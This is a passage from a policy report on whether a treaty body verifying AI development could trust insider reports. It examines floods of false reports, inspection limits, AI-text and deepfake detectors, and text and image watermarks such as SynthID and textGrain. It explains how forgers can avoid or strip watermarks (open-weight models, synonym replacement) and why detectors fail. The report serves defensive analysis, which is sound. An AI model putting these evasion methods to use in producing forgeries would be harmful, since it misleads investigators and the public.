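Ending the payments removed one reason to submit a guess. Better AI tools probably mattered more, since people from more than 20 other software projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

A treaty channel probably would not recover the same way. Curl's source code is public, so better AI models can find more real flaws in it, and a report can include a small program that lets anyone reproduce the flaw. A model cannot find a hidden training run by reading public code, and checking an allegation may take an inspection. Better models would therefore help forgers more reliably than insiders. Curl's experience before March 2026 is the closer parallel, though many people who sent it junk reports sincerely believed they had found a flaw.

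Good reports can also overwhelm the people who read them. The curl project had asked to join a scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November the service sent it 45 alleged vulnerabilities in a single email, as Stenberg described in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers spent days assessing them. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. The maintainers had already refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, and since 26 October they have handled the less serious ones in public to share the work.

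A verification body could not safely stop reading reports for a month, because a party could finish a prohibited training run in that time. It also could not safely publish allegations, because doing so could expose the insiders who made them.

### Two people and 33,000 tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The number of tips it received more than doubled between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, but two people sent a large share of them.

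| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,210 | None reported | 12,210 |
| 2022 | 12,322 | None reported | 12,322 |
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

NAVEX, which sells whistleblower hotlines, compiled the figures up to 2024 from the SEC's reports. The 2025 figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

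Without the two heavy senders, who together sent about 38 tips a day at their peak, the number of tips was roughly flat from 2021 to 2024. The jump in the total after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 therefore came mostly from those two people. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third in 2025. Language models may have contributed to that rise, but the SEC gives no cause for it. The SEC also doesn't say whether the two people used AI or whether their tips were false.

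The SEC could tell that the tips came from two people. If those people had used an anonymous channel and written under different names and in different styles, which a language model makes easy, they might have looked like thousands of independent witnesses. The SEC can also permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five in 2025. The threat of a bar would not deter a state from planting reports, because the state would not be seeking an award.

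### What limits a forger

Leaked files that appeared online on 10 November 2026 give some idea of what mass production costs. They came from John Mark Dougan, a former US marine and deputy sheriff who runs pro-Russian fake news sites from Moscow. According to Cybernews' *Leak reveals how former US marine tried to trick Claude*, Dougan said in a prompt to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that his operation was writing 43,000 articles a month. It cost about $23,000 a month, or 53 cents per article. He added that he could not afford it all.

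These figures may not be accurate. Dougan has called the files genuine but says someone inserted fabricated material, so The Journal's *What could I find among leaked laptop messages of a Russian operator* treats the messages only as leads to verify. A forged insider file would also take more care than a propaganda article. But even if each planted report cost a thousand times as much as one of Dougan's articles, 200 of them would cost a little over $100,000, which almost any state could afford.

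People disagree about whether such low costs greatly increase the amount of false material. Mason Wilder, research director of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, told the New York Times that members had told him AI was increasing expense fraud and making it harder to detect. The law firm Burr & Forman warns in *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* that flawed filings could overwhelm the tribunals that hear US government contract disputes, because refuting a false claim takes far more effort than making one.

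The misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical. They argue that forgery was already cheap before generative AI, and that false material is limited by how many people want it and whether it can reach them.

Dougan's operation offers some support for both views. He could hardly have paid people to write 43,000 articles a month. Yet for the false accusation against Tim Walz in 2024, he still needed someone to play the accuser and someone to spread the story. According to *John Mark Dougan*, in the newsletter Vatnik Soup, his assistant posed as the accuser and Dougan pitched the story himself.

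The sceptics' point about demand is weaker for a treaty channel. The public can ignore most of what appears online, but a verification body has to open every report in case it is genuine, so a forger doesn't need to win its attention. Access could still limit the number of false reports, depending on what people must do to use the channel.

The contract tribunals are a partial test, because everyone who files there must give a name. Burr & Forman counted 31 filings in 2025 with errors typical of AI misuse, mostly citations of court cases that do not exist. The tribunals handle about 3,600 disputes a year, so fewer than 1% had such errors. The count relies mainly on public decisions, so it probably misses some, and these errors were careless mistakes rather than deliberate fabrications. Having to give its name did not stop one company, Oready, from filing 15 protests in eight months, and it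 kept filing after a tribunal dismissed four of them as a punishment. The tribunal could recognise the pattern because the protests were all filed under Oready's name.

A face-to-face meeting is a much stronger barrier to false reports than an anonymous upload form. Under Baker and colleagues' proposed programme, a rival state would have to recruit one of the developer's own employees for each independent-looking witness it wanted, and language models do little to make recruitment easier. Fears of a flood of false reports are therefore justified for anonymous uploads but mostly not for meetings. An employee with a grudge could still bring convincing forged files to a meeting, so AI would still affect the quality of false reports made there.

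### Twenty inspections a year

The MIRI draft offers insiders anonymous channels but limits what the verification body can do with their reports. Article X allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on one party's territory, unless a majority of the Executive Council changes the limit.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the body receives 200 planted reports and 5 genuine ones about a party in one year, each naming a different site. Its staff screen the reports and pass 10% of the planted ones and 80% of the genuine ones. That leaves 20 planted reports and 4 genuine ones, or 24 candidates for 20 inspections. A genuine report is eight times as likely to pass as a planted one (a likelihood ratio of 8), but five out of six candidates are still false.

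If the body picks 20 of the 24 at random, it will visit 3.3 of the genuine sites on average and waste about 17 inspections. It has a 54% chance of missing at least one genuine site that passed triage. Other assumptions give these results, with 5 genuine reports throughout:

| Planted reports | Share of planted reports that pass triage | Candidates | Genuine sites inspected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
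| 50 | 10% | 9 | 4 |
| 200 | 10% | 24 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 30% | 64 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 104 | 0.8 |

If 10% of planted reports pass triage, the limit on inspections has no effect until there are more than 160 of them. Each additional report after that makes inspectors less likely to reach a real violation. Better forgeries can have the same effect, because tripling the share that pass triage adds as many false candidates as tripling the number of planted reports.

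The example is pessimistic in some ways. Many planted reports might name the same site, and one visit could clear it. A forger would need 20 plausible locations to waste 20 inspections. The Council can also ask for more information before it approves a visit. But the limit gives a cheating party a reason to plant reports against itself. It knows which of its buildings look suspicious but are harmless, and each inspection spent on one of them leaves one fewer for the hidden data centre.

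Requiring a meeting would reduce the number of planted reports, but it would also scare off some real insiders. Suppose it cut planted reports from 200 to 10 and genuine ones from 5 to 3. With the original triage rates, the body would inspect 2.4 genuine sites on average and waste only one visit. It would find fewer violations than the anonymous channel does with 200 planted reports, but more than with 1,000. On these assumptions, the two approaches would find about the same number of violations if the anonymous channel received 290 planted reports a year. That many reports would cost about $155,000 even at a thousand times Dougan's price per article.

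## Detectors of machine-generated text, images and audio

A verification body that has 200 doubtful reports but can carry out only 20 inspections would want software that picks out the fakes. Most detectors score each item and flag it as machine-generated if the score is above a threshold chosen by the user. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate (the share of machine-generated items the detector catches) and the false-positive rate (the share of genuine items it wrongly flags).

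Researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Text

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then usually picking a likely one. The oldest detectors look for text made up of likely words. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a simple one that runs a text through a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, and averages the logarithms of the word probabilities. A high average suggests AI. DetectGPT, which is more elaborate, makes small changes to the text and checks whether it becomes less probable. Changes usually lower the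 probability of a model's own text, because the model had already picked likely wording. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, point out that such methods work best with access to the model that wrote the text. A verification body would not know which model a forger used.

Trained classifiers avoid this problem. Their developers collect texts by people and by AI models and train a network to tell the two apart. Pangram, a commercial detector, is trained on human texts paired with closely matching AI ones.

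Recent general-purpose models can detect AI-written text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. On about 36,000 documents from 24 datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. Many of the documents were already public, so the models may have seen them in training, but accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on 200 stories that postdate the detectors' training data.

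Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) got much worse results in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal before ChatGPT and had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. They trained classifiers to detect the rewrites, setting each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers trained and tested on the same version caught nearly all the rewrites. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The failures occurred where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'.

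Nakajima and Mizuno caught more Muse-Glimmer rewrites by adding detectors, but they also wrongly flagged more human abstracts. Running 23 classifiers side by side, one for each version, caught 98.6% of these rewrites but flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of these rewrites. Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000, and its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 rewrites to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer rewrites. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) records that Pangram's maker had advertised 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for an earlier release of the same generation.

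The two studies mostly tested different kinds of text. Desai and colleagues' 97% is for texts that AI wrote from scratch, while the abstracts contained a person's ideas in a model's words. Pangram is also designed to tolerate light AI editing, and its maker has since replaced the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested. For a planted report, the lower figures seem safer to rely on, because a forger can start from a real document and choose which model rewrites it.

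Much insider evidence would also be unlike anything in these tests. Desai and colleagues' datasets contain essays, news, fiction, reviews, and web and academic writing, whereas a chat log consists of short fragments and a training configuration has hardly any prose. A real memo might be partly AI-written, and detectors are less reliable on mixed texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, rarely labeled pre-ChatGPT essays "AI". GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts.

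Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 that an earlier version of Pangram had labeled AI-generated, GPTZero labeled 108 as human-written.

### Images and documents

Image detectors look for patterns that a camera would not leave. Many image generators enlarge a small internal picture, which creates regular relations between neighbouring pixels. Some detectors use a generator to rebuild the image, since it can usually rebuild an AI-made picture more closely than a photograph. JPEG compression can reveal editing because it discards fine detail each time someone saves a picture, so a patch pasted in from another file may have a different compression history from its surroundings.

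Document files carry traces of the software that made them. For *Deepfakes In Litigation* (2025), the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal created three Word documents falsely dated April 2018. ChatGPT produced one, a script backdated another, and someone typed the third after setting back the computer's clock. All three displayed that date, but each file's internal structure and compression showed that it was fake.

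That test needs the original file, because a screenshot or a photo of a printout lacks those traces. An insider who fears being identified has good reason to send one of these instead.

The best-known test of detectors on material from outside the laboratory is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. The items came from 88 websites and were in 52 languages. The researchers labelled them by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation, then ran free and commercial detectors on them.

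| Medium | Best free detector (AUROC) | Best commercial detector (AUROC) | Share of fakes the commercial detector caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.79 | 77% |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.93 | 84% |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.90 | 71% |

The free detectors had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the datasets their makers used, but most did little better than guessing on the new material. Training them on part of that material helped a lot with video and audio, which suggests that outdated training data caused much of the failure.

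The commercial results date from December 2024, and newer detectors do slightly better. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested the product of their own company, BitMind, and report an AUROC of 0.915 on the same images and 0.822 on the videos. But they also report that it catches only 24% of the fake videos at a 1% false positive rate. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a low detection rate at the thresholds people would want to use.

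Ordinary handling of a file also weakens the traces. Messaging apps, for example, often apply JPEG compression to images and shrink them. On another collection of images, BitMind's detector scored 0.936 on the originals, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking.

These figures may not apply to photographs of a secret data centre. Chandra and colleagues removed every image and video without a realistic human face, so their collection has no server halls, invoices or chip shipments. Their retrained detectors were also 9% less accurate on images with overlaid text.

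Tests for forged documents are at an earlier stage. *TextShield-R1* (2026) introduces a collection of about 46,000 fake and 46,000 real images of text, including documents and ID-style cards. It tests detectors on types of image, editing methods and languages absent from their training data. Such tests matter because, according to *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (2026), researchers have often trained detectors on crude automatic edits with visible traces. The detectors learn to spot those traces and fail on careful forgeries.

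### Voice recordings

An audio detector usually starts with the spectrum, the strength of each frequency at each moment. The spectrum of synthetic speech can be too regular or lack some high frequencies. Detectors can also check phase, the point each sound wave has reached in its cycle. Many speech generators produce a spectrum first and then calculate a matching waveform, which requires them to estimate the phase. This estimate can leave patterns that would not appear in a recording of real speech. Some detectors skip these measurements and learn directly from the raw waveform.

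Commercial detectors score highest on audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024, but that score is probably too high. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a clip's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible faults and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether commercial detectors agree with each other.

The researchers also found that, after retraining, the free detectors' accuracy was about 7% lower on languages other than English, 8% lower with background noise and 18% lower with music. Covert recordings are often noisy, and a forger can add noise to a fake. One forensic expert believed someone had done this with the Pikesville clip.

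### A mathematical limit and a reply

Better detectors might fix some of these faults, but Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector can exceed a limit set by how similar human and AI text are:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. It is the largest gap, across all sets of possible texts, between the probability that a person writes a text in the set and the probability that the AI does. It is 0 if the AI writes exactly as people do and 1 if the two never produce the same text.

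At a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank a random AI text above a random human one at most 68% of the time. This limit holds because a detector's detection rate cannot exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. With 1% false positives and a TV of 0.2, a detector can catch at most 21% of AI texts.

The theorem does not determine how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as models improved, and their estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fit that expectation. But Desai and colleagues' detectors caught 97% of AI texts with almost no false positives, which is possible only if TV was about 0.97 or more on that material. Today's models still have a recognisable style when nobody prompts them to disguise it. The limit is more worrying when a forger trains a model on one engineer's messages,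 because the theorem also applies to telling a single person's writing from an imitation of it.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector can become more accurate by examining more text. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, a total variation distance of 0.2. A reader judging by one sentence would be right 60% of the time. Going by the majority of independent sentences, the reader would be right about 85% of the time with 25 sentences and 98% with 101.

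Unless human and AI text are exactly alike, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of each approaches 1 exponentially as the number of samples grows. The number of samples needed for reliable detection grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number needed.

This reply works well for a social media account with many posts, the example Chakraborty and colleagues chose, but less well for a leaked memo. The memo may be short, and its sentences are not independent of each other. The basic result also assumes that all the samples come from the same kind of author, human or machine, which is false if a forger adds two AI-written sentences to a real memo.

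### How many flags would be wrong

The share of flagged items that are false alarms also depends on how many of the items checked are forged. Suppose a verification body receives 1,000 items, of which 50 are forged, and its detector catches 90% of forgeries but wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. It would flag 45 forgeries and about 48 of the 950 genuine items, so a flagged item would be slightly more likely to be genuine than forged.

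The table repeats the calculation with error rates from the tests above, as if they carried over to insider evidence.

| Detector | Fakes caught (of 50) | Genuine items flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example: 90% caught, 5% false positives | 45 | 48 |
| Pangram on Muse-Glimmer rewrites | 10 | 0.2 |
| BitMind on video, at 1% false positives | 12 | 10 |
| The 23 classifiers together, on Muse-Glimmer rewrites | 49 | 113 |

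A flag from Pangram would be strong evidence here that a document is fake, but Pangram would miss 40 of the 50 fakes, so the lack of a flag would be only weak evidence that a document is genuine. Running all 23 classifiers would catch nearly every fake but would also cast doubt on more than 100 honest documents.

Only a large test can show that false positives are rare. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human-written texts, but a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would also flag none of them about 13% of the time. Some groups may also be falsely flagged more often than average. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research that found higher false-positive rates for people writing in a second language, as many insiders would when reporting to an international body.

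### Machine-generated does not mean false

All these calculations assume that forgers use AI and honest insiders do not. Neither half of the assumption holds.

Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that AI models had modified up to 22% of text in computer science papers by September 2024. Staff at AI developers have ready access to these models and probably use them at least as much, for code as well as memos. An authentic internal document may therefore be entirely machine-generated.

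Insiders also have good reasons to run their own words through a model. They may need a translation, or they may want to disguise their style, because models can now recognise authors. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews that had been written for a machine-learning conference in 2020 and never made public. With no web access and no list of candidates, it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Widely published machine-learning researchers are likely sources for a report of a hidden training run, and their employer could run the same test on a leaked statement. Rewriting the statement with AI gives only partial protection, but a cautious source might well do it, and a detector might then flag the statement.

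Suppose, again using invented figures, that 90% of the 50 forgeries and 40% of the 950 genuine items contain AI-written text. A detector that identified AI-written text without error would flag 45 forgeries and 380 genuine items, so about 89% of the flagged items would be genuine. The flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.25 in favour of forgery. If AI use among honest insiders rose to 80%, the ratio would be close to 1 and the flag would be almost worthless. Improving the detector would not help, because the example already assumes it makes no mistakes.

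A detector should also pass false evidence that people made without AI, such as a memo someone wrote by hand or footage of Storm-1516's hired actors. Some detectors now aim to identify whether a person or a model came up with the ideas in a text, as well as which of them wrote the sentences. These might catch a forger who puts a model's story in his own words, but not one who invents the accusation himself.

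A fact-check from November 2026 shows how easily people confuse whether AI made an image with whether its content is true. An image on X appeared to show a memo from a US agency, Homeland Security Investigations, warning staff that an iPhone update let Apple transcribe their conversations. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) declared it fake after four online tools, including a watermark check, indicated that AI had made or edited the image. The agency and Apple had not yet replied. The verdict may well be right, but the tools could show only how the image was made. Someone who had seen a real memo and wanted to hide which copy leaked could have asked a model to recreate it.

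### Sorting and asking questions

Detectors can still help staff decide what to examine first. Alvarez & Marsal suggest giving a language model about a hundred of a person's genuine emails along with a few doubtful ones and asking which differ in vocabulary, greetings or formatting. They treat the answer as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. However, a verification body would often lack the genuine emails, because the accused developer holds them and could choose which to hand over.

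Simple checks of a document's content can be used whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes programs that check whether a document's issue date was a working day in the country concerned, or whether its serial number already appears in a database. An invoice that fails such a check is worth querying with the supplier.

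Investigators can also respond to a flag by questioning the source. An insider who used AI to translate a statement can say so and perhaps supply the original, and one who retyped a memo can explain why. A forger can invent an explanation too, but it gives investigators more details to check. The body should not reject a report because of a flag or move it up the queue because it has none. If the body handled reports with low detector scores faster, forgers would have a reason to write without AI, and honest insiders who disguised their style would wait longest.

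## Watermarks in the output of AI models

Detectors look for traces that AI models leave by accident, but several developers now also add a watermark on purpose. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that software with the right key can find. The software does not have to judge style, so it can work on text that reads exactly like a person's. However, it cannot identify text from models whose developers do not add watermarks.

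### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme for text that later researchers have built on. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The scheme repeats four steps for each new token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary (often 50,000 or more) a score for how well it would fit next.
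2. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ of the tokens, for instance half.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token in the usual way, so it picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.

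With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a model that would otherwise give all tokens equal probability would choose a green one 88% of the time. The mark has little effect where only one word fits. If a model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9% after "Barack", it will still choose that word more than 99% of the time when "Obama" is red.

To check a text, the detector rebuilds the lists with the key and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model. If g of the T tokens are green, the score is:

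z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, a writer who does not know the lists will use about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2. By the formula, chance would produce a score that high in about one text in 90,000.

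Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 texts in 100,000. They tested the scheme on 200-token passages from a small model. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the scheme detected 98.4% of them as watermarked. Most of the missed passages gave the model little choice of words, typically because it was repeating something it had memorised.

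For a given share of green tokens, the score grows with the square root of the number of tokens. A text with 65% green tokens scores 4.2 at 200 tokens but 2.1 at 50, well below the threshold.

The formula also treats each token as an independent coin toss, but real text is less random. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once, but this would leave little to count in a training log made up mostly of repeated phrases. In tests for *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), scores for unmarked text did not quite follow the expected curve. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score gives more false positives in practice than in theory.

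### SynthID and the developers that use it

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its watermarks SynthID. When several words would do equally well, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. The text version, SynthID-Text, derives that number from a key and the preceding few words, as Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains. It does not favour a list of words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match those the key would produce.

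*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a watermarking system for images in which an encoder adds an invisible pattern to the finished picture and a matching decoder looks for it. The encoder works regardless of how the picture was made, so other companies can use it with their own image generators.

Some AI companies now watermark their models' output. OpenAI announced SynthID marks for its images on 19 May and for supported audio on 31 July in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, has also adopted SynthID, according to a headline carried by Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex*. For text, Google has built SynthID into Gemini, as InfoQ (2026) reports, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude worldwide. In October 2026, OpenAI began using its own method, textGrain, to mark the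 output of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only for users in the EU. Customers who use its models through the API have to ask for the mark.

Anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF to OpenAI's public checker, but text detectors are harder to get. Anthropic offers its detector to organisations such as regulators, police and fact-checkers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations.

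A verification body could probably get access to AI developers' watermark detectors, but using them could compromise an investigation. If a leaked memo accused a developer of a hidden training run and the body sent the memo to that developer's detector, the developer would learn what had leaked and could lie about the result. A treaty could avoid this by requiring parties to supply detectors that the body runs on its own computers.

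The body would need one detector for each developer, since each uses its own key. OpenAI tuned the textGrain detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. If ten developers supplied detectors with that error rate and the errors were independent, about 10% of unmarked passages would trigger at least one detector.

### A memo and a recording

SynthID's public detector helped to expose the fake Homeland Security Investigations memo about iPhones in November 2026. The other three tools that Lead Stories used assessed only whether AI was involved, and one put the chance at 98%. The SynthID tool reported that the image was "made or edited with OpenAI", which is more useful because it gives investigators a company to ask about the image.

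A visible mark helped less with a recording that seemed to show President Trump shouting at officials to block the release of files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. A TikTok user posted it in November 2025 in a video that carried the visible mark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and later told fact-checkers that the videos were AI-generated and not meant as fact. Other people put the sound into new videos without the mark, "obscuring its AI origins", according to a report by the monitoring company NewsGuard carried in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard.

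The recording reappeared in January 2026 as "leaked" audio of Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela, in a Facebook post that drew more than 2 million views. Someone had joined it to a real clip of him explaining to a reporter why he is hoarse. Briceño (2026), in *This isn't leaked audio of Donald Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela*, matched the sound to the earlier TikTok posts. An archived copy of one of those posts still showed the Sora watermark.

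Fact-checkers could do this because the clip had been public for two months. A planted report would go straight to the verification body, so there might be no earlier copy to find. A hidden mark in the sound itself would have been more useful here, but OpenAI didn't announce SynthID for audio until almost nine months after the clip first appeared.

### Why a determined forger can avoid the mark

A forger can use a model that adds no watermark. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, run it privately, and choose whether to watermark its output. Watermarking by commercial services also has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that OpenAI's marks do not cover other companies' tools. ChatGPT users outside the EU also get unmarked text by default.

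Marked text can also lose its mark through ordinary editing. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*, reports OpenAI's own results for textGrain:

| Text tested | Share in which the detector found the mark |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens (about 150 words), unedited | About 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | About 95% |
| 400 tokens, separate test, unedited | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
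| The same, with up to 25% replaced | 17% |

The mark weakens quickly because it depends on preceding tokens, so changing one word can disturb it at several positions. Xiang Li, who helped write the technical report on textGrain, told Desmarais that the weakness on short text is a "basic limitation" of text watermarks. Many chat messages are far shorter than 150 words.

textGrain may be worse than some older methods at surviving edits. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied what happens as a text of n tokens gets longer. They let the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrink as n^−p, and let the model's uncertainty about each token shrink as n^−q. In the basic version of textGrain, a detector can find the mark only if p + q < 1/2. For two earlier kinds of watermark, 2p + q < 1 is enough. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, for example, the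 earlier marks remain detectable and textGrain's does not. The conditions are the same when q = 0, so textGrain falls behind only on predictable text. Unfortunately, invoices and configuration files are predictable.

Better engineering could narrow these gaps, but there is a theoretical obstacle to closing them. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. They proved that no strong watermark is possible if two assumptions hold:

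- The attacker can tell whether an output is good enough for its purpose.
- Small changes that often preserve quality can eventually lead from one good output to a wide range of others.

Intuitively, a detector with few false positives must classify most good texts as unmarked, so almost any marked text has many unmarked alternatives that would serve just as well. The result holds even if the attacker does not have the key or know which scheme the developer used. In tests, Zhang and colleagues also defeated three text watermarks and two image watermarks with little loss of quality.

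The assumptions may fail when only one answer is acceptable, but then the model has no freedom to choose its words, so it could not have added a mark either. The theorem guarantees the attacker an equally good text, but not one with the same meaning. That seems unlikely to trouble a forger, who needs a memo that supports the accusation and does not much care how it is worded.

Zhang and colleagues still see a use for weaker watermarks, which survive copying and small changes and make cheating less convenient. These watermarks catch careless people, such as the hoaxer whose Uber Eats badge carried Google's watermark, but a state that plants a report is less likely to be careless.

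### Marks on genuine material

An honest insider who uses Claude to proofread or translate genuine material can add a watermark without meaning to. Proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, but a translation carries it throughout because Claude chooses every word. Photographs have the same problem. Google Photos will put a hidden mark in images that people edit with AI, according to another headline carried by Digital Trends.

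An accused party could also add an AI watermark to a copy of a genuine leaked photograph, circulate the copy and point to the watermark as proof of forgery. The verification body could respond by testing the file the insider originally sent, if it had kept that file.

A false mark in text is harder to rule out. In the green-list scheme, anyone who has the key can write text full of green words. A study by the European Commission (2026) assesses text-marking techniques partly on how hard the mark is to learn and forge. A developer accused of a hidden training run has the key to its own watermark, so its claim that a leaked memo carries the mark should be treated as weak evidence that the memo is fabricated. Even if the claim is true, an employee might have written the memo with the company's own model.

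### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones by 2 December 2026. The later date comes from an amending regulation that the EU published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the extra time does not apply to the Act's other transparency duties.

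DLA Piper (2026) reports that the European Commission issued guidelines on these duties on 20 July. Around 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on marking. Desmarais found no clear legal benchmark for how well a watermark must work, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

California's AI transparency rules took effect in the same week in August as the EU's, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The firm also says the EU's separate duty to disclose AI-generated text generally applies only to text published to inform the public on certain topics, and not if a person legally responsible for the publication has properly reviewed it. The duty would probably not cover a confidential report to a verification body.

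These laws should increase the share of AI output that carries a mark, but they will do little to restrain an intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

### How much a mark should count

How strongly a watermark suggests forgery depends on the type of item. An honest insider may well have used AI on a memo, but has much less reason to send an AI-generated photograph of a server hall. Suppose, as an invented example, that the detector finds a mark in 20% of forged photographs and 0.5% of genuine ones. A mark then has a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of forgery. If the body had thought the photograph equally likely to be forged or genuine, it should now be about 98% sure that it is forged. If more insiders edited their photographs with AI, so that the detector found a mark in 5% of genuine ones, the ratio would fall to 4 and the probability of forgery to 80%.

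A mark can be strong evidence of forgery, but if the detector finds none, the probability that the photograph is genuine rises only from 50% to about 55%, because 80% of the forgeries have no detectable mark either. OpenAI draws no conclusion when its own checker finds nothing, and a verification body should do the same.

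## Signed recordings from cameras and phones

While watermarks identify AI output, camera and phone makers are trying to mark genuine recordings as people take them. The device signs each photograph so anyone can later check that the file came from that kind of device and that nobody has altered it since. Most manufacturers follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google and Sony. C2PA calls the signed records Content Credentials.

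### One photograph from capture to check

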